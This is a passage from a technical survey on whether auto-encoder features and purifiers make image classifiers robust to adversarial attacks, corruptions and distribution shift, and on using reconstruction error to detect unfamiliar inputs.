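They got a similar result inside the code of an auto-encoder, where they set random parts of the difference between the adversarial and clean images' codes to zero. With 75% of the difference removed, accuracy under projected gradient descent was about 48%.

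These deletions were random, so a trained denoiser might do better by removing the most harmful part of a perturbation first. But the experiment shows that a low reconstruction error is poor evidence of safety, even against an attacker who has not adapted to the cleaning. Cleaning can bring an adversarial image much closer to the original and still leave enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier.

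### MagNet and hidden gradients

MagNet's good results came from tests against attackers who ignored its auto-encoders, which made it an obvious target for adaptive tests. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner reported that they could defeat it with only slightly more distortion than usual, without access to the auto-encoders' parameters. This is a serious problem for MagNet's main protection against informed attackers, its random choice among eight auto-encoders.

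Other defences seemed to withstand informed attackers because the attacks weren't working properly. Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error. If a cleaning step includes rounding, randomness or a long internal search, that gradient may be missing, misleading or too slow to compute. The attack then fails even when a small harmful perturbation exists, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences had this flaw, and that attacks with approximate or averaged gradients could get around it.

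Two image-cleaning defences lost most of their accuracy under attacks of this kind. PixelDefend moves an image towards pixel values that are likely under a generative model, and ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 as 9% for PixelDefend and 15% for ME-Net, although both had a clean accuracy of 94% or more.

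### Later tests of DiffPure

This criticism applies less to DiffPure, because Nie and colleagues' own attacks took the purifier into account. But they computed the gradients with an approximation that can overstate robust accuracy, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. The table lists results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and an attacker who knew about the purifier.

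| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients that bypass the purifier, averaged over random runs | 81.45 |
| AutoAttack, in Nie and colleagues' own test | 70.64 |
| AutoAttack, as Nguyen and colleagues list it | 63.06 |
| 200 steps of projected gradient descent, averaged over 20 random runs | 46.84 |

Every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the most informative. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) quotes an even lower one, 42.2%, from another group's test with 200 steps and 20 random runs. That is more than 20 points below DiffPure's original result, and DiffPure now falls well short of the best adversarially trained classifiers, which score above 60%.

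Hoang and colleagues also cite tests in which the attacker knew the random numbers the purifier would use. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, two versions of diffusion purification had accuracies of only 16.8% and 4.98%. An operator can usually keep random numbers secret, and Hoang and colleagues accept that this setting may be less practical. Even so, the results suggest that much of diffusion purification's remaining robustness comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. Nie and colleagues' own test with a deterministic reverse process supports the same conclusion.

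### Adding more noise

Nguyen and colleagues tried to improve diffusion purification with NADD, a method that adds far more noise than DiffPure does. NADD uses the input image as a guide while it removes the noise, pulling the result at each step towards a target a short random distance from the input. The target is close enough to preserve the object in the photograph, but far enough away that NADD should not rebuild the perturbation.

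Guiding a purifier with the adversarial image risks reconstructing the perturbation, so the guidance has to stop before purification ends. When Nguyen and colleagues continued it throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the diffusion model reconstructed the perturbation.

On ImageNet, NADD had a robust accuracy of 44.23% under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. The attacker had full access to the system and averaged gradients over 20 random runs. The best earlier purifier in the comparison scored 42.15%, and the best adversarially trained model scored 39.11%. NADD's clean accuracy was 76.23%, and it took about 1 second per image, compared with 47 seconds for that earlier purifier.

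However, the 44.23% was measured on 512 images, and the choice of images alone gives it a standard error of about 2.2 points ($\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.56/512} \approx 0.022$). The lead over the earlier purifier could therefore be due to chance. This is somewhat less likely for the lead over adversarial training.

The choice of attack is a bigger concern. Nguyen and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for two attacks, both with full access and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The table compares NADD with an adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture.

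| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Projected gradient descent, 200 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 90.22 | 71.09 | 59.52 |
| Adversarial training | 87.51 | 63.38 | 66.01 |

AutoAttack is the stronger of the two attacks against the adversarially trained classifier, but much the weaker against NADD. NADD leads by almost eight points under AutoAttack, but adversarial training leads by about four if we judge each defence by its worst result. Nguyen and colleagues report only the AutoAttack result for ImageNet. A similar drop under the other attack would put NADD below adversarial training there, so the 44.23% is best treated as provisional.

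NADD does better against $\ell_2$ attacks. Its worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.5 was 81.03%, slightly above the 78.80% of the best adversarially trained model of that architecture. Like other purifiers, it doesn't need separate training for each norm.

Nguyen and colleagues say that their gains do not depend on hiding gradients, but they conjecture that more noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model." If so, better estimates could remove part of the gain. They call for tests with attacks tailored to NADD's noise and correction steps.

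### Purification without randomness

Hoang and colleagues took the opposite approach with PurSAMERE, which uses no fresh randomness when it cleans an image. Their reason was that a defence whose strength depends on secret noise is hard to evaluate. Given an input, PurSAMERE searches nearby for an image that a denoiser would reproduce well. It measures this with the expected reconstruction error

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big\|x - r^*(x+\sigma\xi)\big\|^2,$$

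where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $r^*$ is the best denoiser for noise of variance $\sigma^2$. PurSAMERE uses a fixed set of noise samples to estimate this average, so the same input always gives the same result.

The two-dimensional ellipse from the earlier sections shows what the search does. On an axis where the clean data have variance $v$, the best denoiser multiplies its input by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, and a point at position $x$ on that axis contributes

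$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(v+\sigma^2)^2}\,x^2$$

to the error, plus a constant. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the factor in front of $x^2$ is about 8.3 on the thin axis, where $v = 0.01$, and about 0.083 on the wide axis, where $v = 1$. Moving a point back towards the manifold therefore reduces the error a hundred times faster than moving it along the manifold. If the search could go far enough, it would also pull the point towards the centre of the wide axis, and so erase any information about the class there. For this reason, PurSAMERE limits how far it may move an image.

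Its results on CIFAR-10 show this trade-off. All the attacks below used 20 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The grey-box attacker knew only the classifier, while the white-box attacker knew the whole system, including its fixed noise samples.

| Largest $\ell_2$ distance the search may move an image | Clean (%) | Grey-box (%) | White-box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
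| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

With the smallest search distance, accuracy was almost 40 points lower when the attacker knew the purifier. A larger distance reduced this gap to 15 points but lowered clean accuracy. In a longer white-box test, with 200 steps on 1,000 images, accuracy at the largest distance was 67.9%. Under $\ell_2$ attacks of size 1 it was 63.9%.

These are strong results against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but the attack relied on approximate gradients. Differentiating through PurSAMERE's search is difficult, so Hoang and colleagues treated the purifier as if it passed gradients through unchanged. DiffPure scored above 80% against an attack of this kind and below 50% against a better one. An attack with approximate gradients can't guarantee a lower bound on accuracy, although Hoang and colleagues describe the deterministic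 setting as giving a reliable one. PurSAMERE's figures are upper bounds like the others, and a better way to differentiate through the search could lower them.

### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

An attacker may not need access to the exact purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, created adversarial images by attacking one diffusion purifier together with its classifier, then tested those images on other purifiers. The attacker could not query the other purifiers or use their gradients. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, the images succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion.

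To avoid inflated results, Wang and colleagues counted only images that all the systems classified correctly before the attack. They kept the perturbations small because a large one can confuse any classifier just by spoiling the image. They also used a simple version of projected gradient descent, so the result doesn't depend on an attack designed to transfer.

Every system used the same classifier, which makes the attacker's task easier. Wang and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since attacks made with a weak purifier transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion purifiers. The result still applies most directly when the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier, which is roughly the position of Carlini and Wagner's attacker against MagNet.

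If purifiers share weaknesses in this way, keeping a purifier secret or switching between several at random gives little protection. The evidence for auto-encoders is indirect. Wang and colleagues list two purifiers based on variational auto-encoders but did not test them, and they did not test NADD or PurSAMERE either.

### Masked auto-encoders under attack

Auto-encoders are also still used to produce features. A masked auto-encoder learns to fill in the missing parts of a photograph, typically with 75% of its patches hidden, and engineers then fine-tune the encoder as part of a classifier. If learning to repair images made features stable, this demanding repair task should help stabilize them.

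Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, found the opposite. They compared five ways of pretraining the same architecture, ViT-B/16, before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. BEiT and PeCo also fill in hidden patches, but they predict a discrete label summarising each patch rather than the patch's pixels. MoCo v3 learns by comparing altered copies of images, without reconstructing them. The attacker had full access to the fine-tuned classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent under $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.5/255 and 1/255, and the PGD columns use 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

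| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| Masked auto-encoder | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The masked auto-encoder has better clean accuracy than supervised pretraining but the lowest accuracy under every attack, except where it ties with BEiT at zero. None of the five models is robust in an absolute sense. AutoAttack at 1/255 reduces the accuracy of all five almost to zero, even though the perturbation limits here are far smaller than the 4/255 common in tests of defences.

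Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reconstruction target. To predict exact pixels, a network has to represent fine texture and even noise, which are medium- and high-frequency parts of the image. Adversarial perturbations of natural images tend to lie in the same frequencies. In line with this, filtering the fine detail out of clean images reduced the masked auto-encoder's accuracy more than that of the other models.

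Huang and colleagues' best evidence that the choice of pretraining target affects robustness comes from adding a second term to the objective, which compares the reconstruction with the original in another network's feature space. This raised accuracy from 1.9% to 9.3% under projected gradient descent at 1/255 and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack, with slightly better clean accuracy. Fine-tuning may also contribute, because the masked auto-encoder's features were disturbed unusually strongly only in the last three layers, which they think fine-tuning probably changes the most.

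Huang and colleagues also propose a defence that adds learned patterns to the medium and high frequencies of each input. Accuracy at 1/255 rose to 69.3% under projected gradient descent, but only to 15.9% under AutoAttack. This gap suggests that the patterns partly hinder one kind of attack instead of making the classifier stable. Huang and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy under projected gradient descent was still 53.8% when they made the selection of patterns differentiable. However, accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.0% in that version, and AutoAttack is still the better measure of robustness.

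### Adding attacks to masked pretraining

One possible response is to add adversarial perturbations during pretraining, so that the encoder learns to repair them too. Huang and colleagues tried this as a baseline. They perturbed the visible patches to make the hidden ones harder to reconstruct, and trained the network to recover the clean pixels. At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 1.9% to 8.4%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0.0%.

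*MIMIR* (2023) also uses masked pretraining for adversarial robustness, with a method based on mutual information, and then fine-tunes the encoder. In *AEMIM*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the attack. They found that perturbations aimed at the reconstruction error interfered with ordinary learning, because the network became better at reconstructing adversarial images than clean ones. Their perturbations instead push the encoder's code as far as possible from the code of the clean image, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. They train the network on both the clean and the perturbed images. The perturbed images pass through separate normalisation layers, which they discard after pretraining.

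The gains under attack were small. Xiang and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16, pretrained with AEMIM and then fine-tuned, on 5,000 ImageNet images using attacks with full access to the network. Under 20 steps of projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.002, or about 0.5/255, its accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 11.9% for an ordinary masked auto-encoder that had trained for twice as many epochs. Under a single-step attack, AEMIM was slightly better at a limit of 1/255 (44.3% against 42.8%) and slightly worse at 8/255 (32.1% against 33.0%). Each epoch of AEMIM pretraining also took more than twice as long as an epoch of ordinary pretraining.

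AEMIM remained less robust than adversarially trained models. This isn't surprising, because its fine-tuning used no adversarial examples and so did nothing to keep the features stable, as with the early denoising auto-encoders.

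## Whether learned features hold up under corruptions and shifts absent from training

Features that fail under attack might still work on images with fog, blur or unfamiliar artwork, because an attacker searches for the worst possible change, while these changes aren't chosen to fool the model. In tests so far, auto-encoder features do better than supervised ones on some unfamiliar shifts and worse on others, and reconstruction seems to account for only part of the difference.

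### How masked auto-encoders learn

Much of the recent evidence concerns masked auto-encoders. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) use five steps to train a masked auto-encoder.

1. Cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and hide 147 of them (75%) at random.
2. Pass the 49 visible patches through the encoder. This is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that handles an image as a set of patches and lets each one draw on all the others.
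3. Add a placeholder for every hidden patch, tagged with its position, and let a small decoder predict the missing pixels.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error on the hidden patches.
5. Discard the decoder, add a classification layer to the encoder, and fine-tune the two on complete, labelled images.

With $M$ for the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ for the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ for the prediction, step 4 minimises

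$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\|\hat{x}_i-x_i\|^2.$$

This is a denoising auto-encoder whose corruption removes whole patches. The corruption has to be heavy because a network can fill in a single missing patch just by extending nearby lines and textures. (BERT, a language model that learns by the same principle, typically hides only 15% of its text.)

On ImageNet, a large encoder reached 84.9% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 82.5% for the same network trained from scratch on labels. With the encoder frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top, accuracy was 73.5%. Fine-tuning improves accuracy substantially, so robustness results for a fine-tuned model reflect both pretraining and fine-tuning.

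He and colleagues showed how sensitive an encoder can be to a mismatch between pretraining and use. When they gave the placeholders to the encoder as well as the decoder, linear-probing accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attribute the drop to the placeholders filling most of the encoder's input during pretraining but being absent from the complete images it received later.

In the standard masked auto-encoder, the encoder receives only intact patches, so pretraining covers missing content but not degraded content such as noisy or blurred pixels. On the coverage view, the model should therefore handle occlusion well but have no special advantage with noise.

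### Synthetic and realistic shifts

*How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect auto-encoders to be more robust than the coverage of their training data alone would suggest. A supervised network needs only enough information to predict the label. If two features predict it equally well, the network can ignore one and then fail when the other stops being reliable. An auto-encoder has to rebuild the whole input, so training encourages it to record both.

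Their clearest test uses images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, a 0 always accompanies a car and a 1 always accompanies a plane. In the shifted data the pairs are random, and the classifier has to identify the photograph. A supervised encoder could have learned to read only the digit.

Shi and colleagues compared one supervised method with four auto-encoders, three of them variational, and three self-supervised methods. The self-supervised methods train an encoder to give two altered copies of an image similar codes, without reconstructing the image. Besides the joined images, they used coloured shapes whose colour indicates the shape in training but not in testing. For realistic shifts, they used Camelyon17, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue scans from a hospital absent from training, and FMoW, where the task is to identify the type of infrastructure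 in satellite images.

They froze each encoder and trained a new linear classifier on a small amount of labelled data from the shifted population. A classifier trained on the original data might rely on the digit even when the code also describes the photograph, so retraining let them judge the code separately from that mistake. For Camelyon17 and FMoW, they trained the new classifier on 10% of the shifted test data and tested it on the other 90%.

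The table gives each family's average accuracy in per cent. The figures in brackets are for a classifier trained only on the original data, calculated from the differences that Shi and colleagues report. For FMoW, accuracy is for the worst-scoring group of images.

| Task | Auto-encoders | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph beside a digit | 79.9 (50.6) | 86.1 (51.3) | 51.5 (50.7) |
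| Shape of a coloured figure | 52.5 (33.4) | 82.7 (33.4) | 44.0 (33.3) |
| Camelyon17 | 86.9 (55.2) | 89.8 (81.0) | 86.8 (79.4) |
| FMoW | 22.8 (15.5) | 29.6 (22.3) | 35.6 (28.7) |

The main figures partly support the argument. On the joined images, the auto-encoders' codes contain information about the photograph that the supervised code lacks.

The figures in brackets are much less encouraging. On both synthetic tasks, every family scores close to chance, which is 50% on one and 33.3% on the other. On Camelyon17, the auto-encoders fall well behind the other two families, and the three variational ones score between 49% and 51%, where chance is 50%. Retraining the classifier shows that the information is in the code, but it requires labelled scans from the new hospital. The main figures therefore don't test whether a system would work under a wholly unseen shift, such as on its first day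 in a new hospital.

Retraining the classifier also affects shift sensitivity, Shi and colleagues' measure of stability. Shift sensitivity is the original classifier's accuracy on original data minus the retrained classifier's accuracy on shifted data. On Camelyon17, it is −0.2 points for auto-encoder features and 3.5 for supervised features. Without retraining, accuracy drops by 31.5 points for auto-encoder features and 10.9 for supervised features.

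On FMoW, the auto-encoders' sensitivity was 5.0 points, compared with 37.7 for supervised features. But the auto-encoders started at only 27.8% accuracy and the supervised network at 73.3%, and the supervised network was still more accurate after its much larger drop. Shi and colleagues suspect that reconstruction wastes capacity on fine detail, and they warn against relying on auto-encoders for large, complex tasks. Huang and colleagues blame the same attention to fine detail for the masked auto-encoder's weakness under attack.

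The auto-encoders' advantage is also mostly confined to extreme cases. When Shi and colleagues selected the Camelyon17 training scans so that the hospital fully predicted the diagnosis, the auto-encoders scored 83.1% with a retrained classifier, the self-supervised methods 80.9% and the supervised one 73.4%. But on the coloured shapes, the supervised encoder learned shape from a few exceptions in the training data. Its codes allowed perfect accuracy once colour no longer perfectly predicted shape, even at a correlation of 0.75, while the auto-encoders stayed at around 50%.

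### Pretrained models on the ImageNet test sets

ImageNet's variants are a stricter test because the classifier gets no labelled examples from them. A ViT-B/16 scores 35.1% on ImageNet-A after masked pretraining and fine-tuning, compared with 24.2% after supervised training. On ImageNet-R, the scores are 49.3% and 43.5%. On ImageNet-C, however, the masked auto-encoder does worse, with a mean corruption error of 51.6 against 49.7 for the supervised model.

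*SupMAE* (Liang, Li and Marculescu, 2022) reports that a masked auto-encoder is more accurate than a supervised model on ImageNet-A (35.9% against 27.9%), ImageNet-R (48.3% against 45.3%) and ImageNet-Sketch (34.5% against 32.0%), but has a higher corruption error (51.7 against 47.4).

The masked auto-encoder is more accurate on clean images in both comparisons, yet it does better on ImageNet-A and worse on corrupted images. Clean accuracy cannot explain the higher corruption error, because better clean accuracy should have lowered it. It may explain some of the gain on ImageNet-A, because those images were hard for older networks and a slightly better classifier can gain a lot on them, but it is unlikely to explain 8 to 11 points.

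These models have also usually trained on changes similar to some of those in ImageNet-C, because fine-tuning a masked auto-encoder normally includes random changes to brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out that many of these changes are among the shifts in the benchmarks, and they liken the practice to training on the test set.

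In the more recent *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about which shifts are hard. They found strong resistance to blur, occlusion and most of ImageNet-C, but trouble with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. They tested a fine-tuned masked auto-encoder on 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 89.8% under the mildest blur and 80.8% under the strongest. For occlusion, they hid the patches that the network relied on most. Accuracy stayed high with half of them hidden and was still 60.8% with 90% hidden.

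The disagreement arises because Shrivastava and colleagues report absolute accuracy without a supervised model for comparison. An accuracy of 35% on ImageNet-A is low but still well above 24%. Accuracy above 75% on many of ImageNet-C's corruptions is good, but a supervised network might do as well or better, and the corruption errors above suggest that it would. Their results by type of corruption fit the coverage view, since the model performed well with missing patches and lost accuracy fastest under noise.

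Shrivastava and colleagues also measured the stability of the code directly, by averaging the encoder's outputs over all patches and comparing the direction of this average for clean and disturbed images. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the direction is unchanged. Under the strongest blur, the mean similarity was 0.79, but it was about 0.915 for images that the model still classified correctly and 0.289 for the ones it got wrong. With 80% of images in the first group, these two figures average to

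$$0.8\times 0.915 + 0.2\times 0.289 \approx 0.79.$$

Blur barely moves most codes but moves a minority far, which the average doesn't show. Measuring how far codes move tests feature stability more directly than measuring accuracy does. But the encoder had already been fine-tuned on labels, so the stability may not come from masked pretraining.

### Pretraining on noise or blur instead of masks

If masked pretraining does little for robustness to noise because the visible patches are always clean, pretraining with a different corruption might help. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this on ImageNet in *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*. They pretrained separate models to remove heavy Gaussian noise, undo blur, and restore detail to images shrunk to an eighth of their width and height (super-resolution). Their own method, masked frequency modelling, removes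 either the coarse or the fine structure of an image and trains the network to restore it. They then gave all the models the same kind of fine-tuning on labelled images.

The table gives mean corruption error for ImageNet-C, where lower is better, and percentage accuracy for the rest.

| Pretraining of a ViT-B/16 | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
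| None (supervised) | 81.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Masked patches | 82.9 | 52.3 | 31.5 | 48.3 | 33.8 |
| Super-resolution | 82.4 | 46.3 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| Deblurring | 81.7 | 49.2 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 33.2 |
| Denoising | 82.7 | 47.8 | 30.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Masked frequencies | 83.1 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 48.6 | 34.8 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that models pretrained on these other corruptions are generally more robust than models pretrained on masked patches. This held under adversarial attack and on ImageNet-C, where all four had a lower error than the masked auto-encoder. But deblurring did worse than masking on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and denoising did worse on ImageNet-A.

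The gain on ImageNet-C may come partly from overlap with the training corruptions, since the test set includes several kinds of noise and blur. The mean across corruptions doesn't separate the gain on these familiar types from the gain on fog or compression. Overlap doesn't guarantee an improvement, though, because deblurring led to a slightly higher corruption error than supervised training.

The effect also depends on the architecture. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, denoising raised its corruption error from 77.0 to 78.0, while super-resolution lowered it to 73.6. They suggest that convolutional networks already capture fine detail well, so learning to restore it helps them less than it helps transformers. The comparison with masked auto-encoders also isn't perfectly controlled, because their other models used a different decoder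 and measured reconstruction error by frequency instead of by pixel.

### Whether the objective or the data explains the gains

Pretrained models can differ in their training images as well as their objective. The best-known example is CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. It is unusually robust to distribution shift, but it differs from ordinary classifiers in its objective, data and use of language.

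*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests which factors explain CLIP's large gains in robustness. Its experiments rule out the size of the training set, the captions and the training objective. Replacing captioned ImageNet pictures with YFCC, a collection of photographs from the web, changed robustness substantially. The paper concludes that the training distribution is the main cause and that everything else has little or no effect.

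*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question, though it too treats controlling for the pretraining data as essential. It also notes that models trained on images and text in other ways are robust, which is at least consistent with a data-based explanation.

CLIP is not an auto-encoder, so these results apply to auto-encoders only by analogy. The comparisons in this section allow a more direct check because they hold the pretraining images fixed. Xie and colleagues used only ImageNet, and the corruption error of their transformers still ranged from 46.3 to 52.3. Liang and colleagues changed the objective alone in a simpler way, by adding a classification task to masked pretraining on the same images. This lowered the corruption error from 51.7 to 48.1 and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 48.3% to 51.0%,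 with almost no change on ImageNet-A. (Their model also needed far fewer passes through the data.)

So the objective does matter when the data stay the same, but there is less evidence that reconstruction is what helps. MoCo v3 and DINO, a similar method, don't use reconstruction. With a ViT-B/16, they score 33.2% and 35.5% on ImageNet-A and about 48% on ImageNet-R, close to the masked auto-encoder, and their corruption errors are much lower, at 46.2 and 45.5. Other forms of pretraining without labels seem to provide most of the gain that masked auto-encoders show over supervised training on these shifts.

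Results on ImageNet-R also count against a literal version of the coverage view. ImageNet was designed to contain few paintings or embroideries, yet changing only the pretraining task improved accuracy on them by several points. Even the best of these models still gets about half of the renditions wrong, and larger gains probably require training on different images. A decisive experiment would be to pretrain masked auto-encoders on collections with and without artwork, fine-tune them identically, and compare the effect of including artwork with the effect of changing the pretraining task.

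### Rotated digits

Bidart and Wong (2019), in *Affine Variational Autoencoders*, trained a variational auto-encoder on upright MNIST digits and tested it on rotated ones. The reconstructions got steadily worse as the angle increased to around 120°, where the loss peaked. The loss then fell because many digits, such as 8, look like upright digits when turned by 180°.

Adding rotated digits to the training data helped, but the model then needed a longer code to reach a similar loss. Bidart and Wong therefore left the network unchanged and adjusted the input. Their method tries several rotations of a test digit, picks the one with the lowest loss, and refines the angle by gradient descent. After decoding, it rotates the output back. The average loss over rotations between 0° and 180° fell from 684.4 to 608.6, and the loss varied fairly little with the angle.

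This works because the designers knew that the unfamiliar variation would be a rotation or something similar. They also tried stretching and slanting, where the loss fell by 14%. Labels are still needed to decide which variation is irrelevant. When the designers trained a model on digits at all angles and let it set each digit's orientation, it learned to encode 6s and 9s as rotated versions of each other.

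### Adapting the network to the test image

Gandelsman and colleagues also adapt at test time, but they change the network's weights and need no list of likely distortions. They argue that preparing for every possible shift is hard, while the test image contains evidence about the shift that has occurred. A masked auto-encoder can train on that image because it doesn't need a label.

They start from a pretrained masked auto-encoder, larger than the ViT-B/16 models above, and freeze its encoder $f_0$. They train a transformer classifier $h_0$ on the encoder's output, using only crops and mirror images of ordinary photographs. They then apply the following procedure to each test image $x$.

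1. Make 128 copies of the image, each with a different random 75% of its patches hidden.
2. Take a gradient step that reduces the error in reconstructing the hidden patches, and repeat with new masks for 20 steps. This gives an encoder $f_x$ adapted to the image.
3. Classify the complete image with $h_0(f_x(x))$.
4. Restore the original weights before the next image.

Because of the last step, the method doesn't assume that successive images share a corruption. Freezing the encoder while training the classifier also matters, because if the two were trained together, the classifier would come to rely on features specific to recognition, which the reconstruction steps would then destroy.

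The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The first two columns are fixed models.

| Corruption | Fine-tuned encoder | Frozen encoder | Frozen encoder, then adapted to each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.0 | 17.4 | 30.5 |
| Glass blur | 15.7 | 18.4 | 36.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 32.4 | 31.6 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 36.4 | 38.6 | 44.7 |
| Low contrast | 7.8 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
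| Brightness | 67.5 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 15 types | 34.4 | 32.1 | 43.3 |

Adaptation improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions, by 11 points on average. This is good evidence that reconstruction can help with unfamiliar corruptions, because Gandelsman and colleagues deliberately excluded anything resembling them from training. Accuracy is still far lower than on clean photographs, and the model fails on almost all low-contrast images.

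It may seem odd that this works at all, since the network learns to reconstruct the corrupted image and never gets a clean one. For noise there is a simple reason. Suppose the test image is $x+n$, where the noise $n$ averages zero and is independent from patch to patch. The visible patches then contain no information about the noise in the hidden ones. If $p$ is the prediction for the hidden patches, its expected error is

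$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p-(x+n)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|p-x\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|n\|^2.$$

The network can't change the last term, so the best it can do is predict the clean patch. In practice it could start to memorise the noise, because every step uses the same image, but 20 steps leave little time for that.

Fog, unlike noise, is smooth, so the visible patches show how foggy the hidden ones are, and the network has to learn to rebuild the fog. The gains partly fit this account, at 13 to 15 points for the three kinds of noise and 6 for fog. But the largest gains are for elastic distortion and glass blur, which this account doesn't explain.

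Accuracy depends on both the task and the optimiser used at test time. An earlier method by some of the same researchers had the network predict the angle of a rotated image. This lowered accuracy on classes usually photographed from above, where every orientation looks plausible. Masked reconstruction raised accuracy on the same classes. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for pretraining, too many steps reduced accuracy, and there is no way to tell from one test image when to stop. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, accuracy kept improving beyond 20 steps.

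Adaptation takes a lot of compute, since every image requires training on 2,560 masked copies. It is also consistent with the coverage argument, because it adds the test image to the training data.

Later work has extended the method to other kinds of input. *MATE* (2022) adapts to a single 3D point cloud, a set of points that describes an object's surface, by hiding part of it and reconstructing the hidden part. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) updates the model on each frame of a video. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) adapts to long videos by predicting the next frame instead of reconstructing the current one.

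## Whether an auto-encoder can tell that an input is outside its training data

Detecting an unfamiliar input is useful even when a system can't handle it. For example, a tissue scan from a new hospital could go to a pathologist instead of a classifier. Auto-encoders seem suited to detecting such inputs because they are trained to lower reconstruction error only on familiar ones. If their features are robust only on inputs like the training data, a large reconstruction error might at least flag inputs that are unlike it.

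### Setting the alarm

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Train an auto-encoder on normal examples only.
2. Compute the squared reconstruction error $e(x)$ for each example in a separate set of clean data. (Errors on the training examples themselves tend to be too low.)
3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, and set the threshold so that this share of the held-out examples exceeds it.
4. Flag any later input whose error is above the threshold.

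With 10,000 held-out images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is roughly the 100th-largest error. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) lists this control over false alarms as one advantage of the method for radar. For railways, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) emphasises that the method needs no labelled faults, which are scarce.

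The false-alarm rate will be about right for new clean data from the same population, however bad the auto-encoder is. If the errors were random numbers, the threshold would still flag 1% of clean inputs, but it would also flag only 1% of unfamiliar ones. Testing on clean data therefore doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm will catch. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality, since a flexible auto-encoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well.

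### A remote point with no error

The two-dimensional ellipse from the earlier sections, with variance 1 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second, shows how the alarm can fail. A linear auto-encoder with a code of one number does best by keeping the first coordinate and replacing the second with 0:

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1, 0), \qquad e(x) = x_2^2.$$

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.066. The point (0, 0.5) has an error of 0.25, so it is flagged. The point (100, 0) lies a hundred standard deviations from the centre, but its error is exactly 0, so it looks more normal than practically every training example.

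The same thing can happen in any auto-encoder. The reconstruction is always something that the decoder can produce, so

$$e(x) \;\ge\; \min_z \|x - g(z)\|^2.$$

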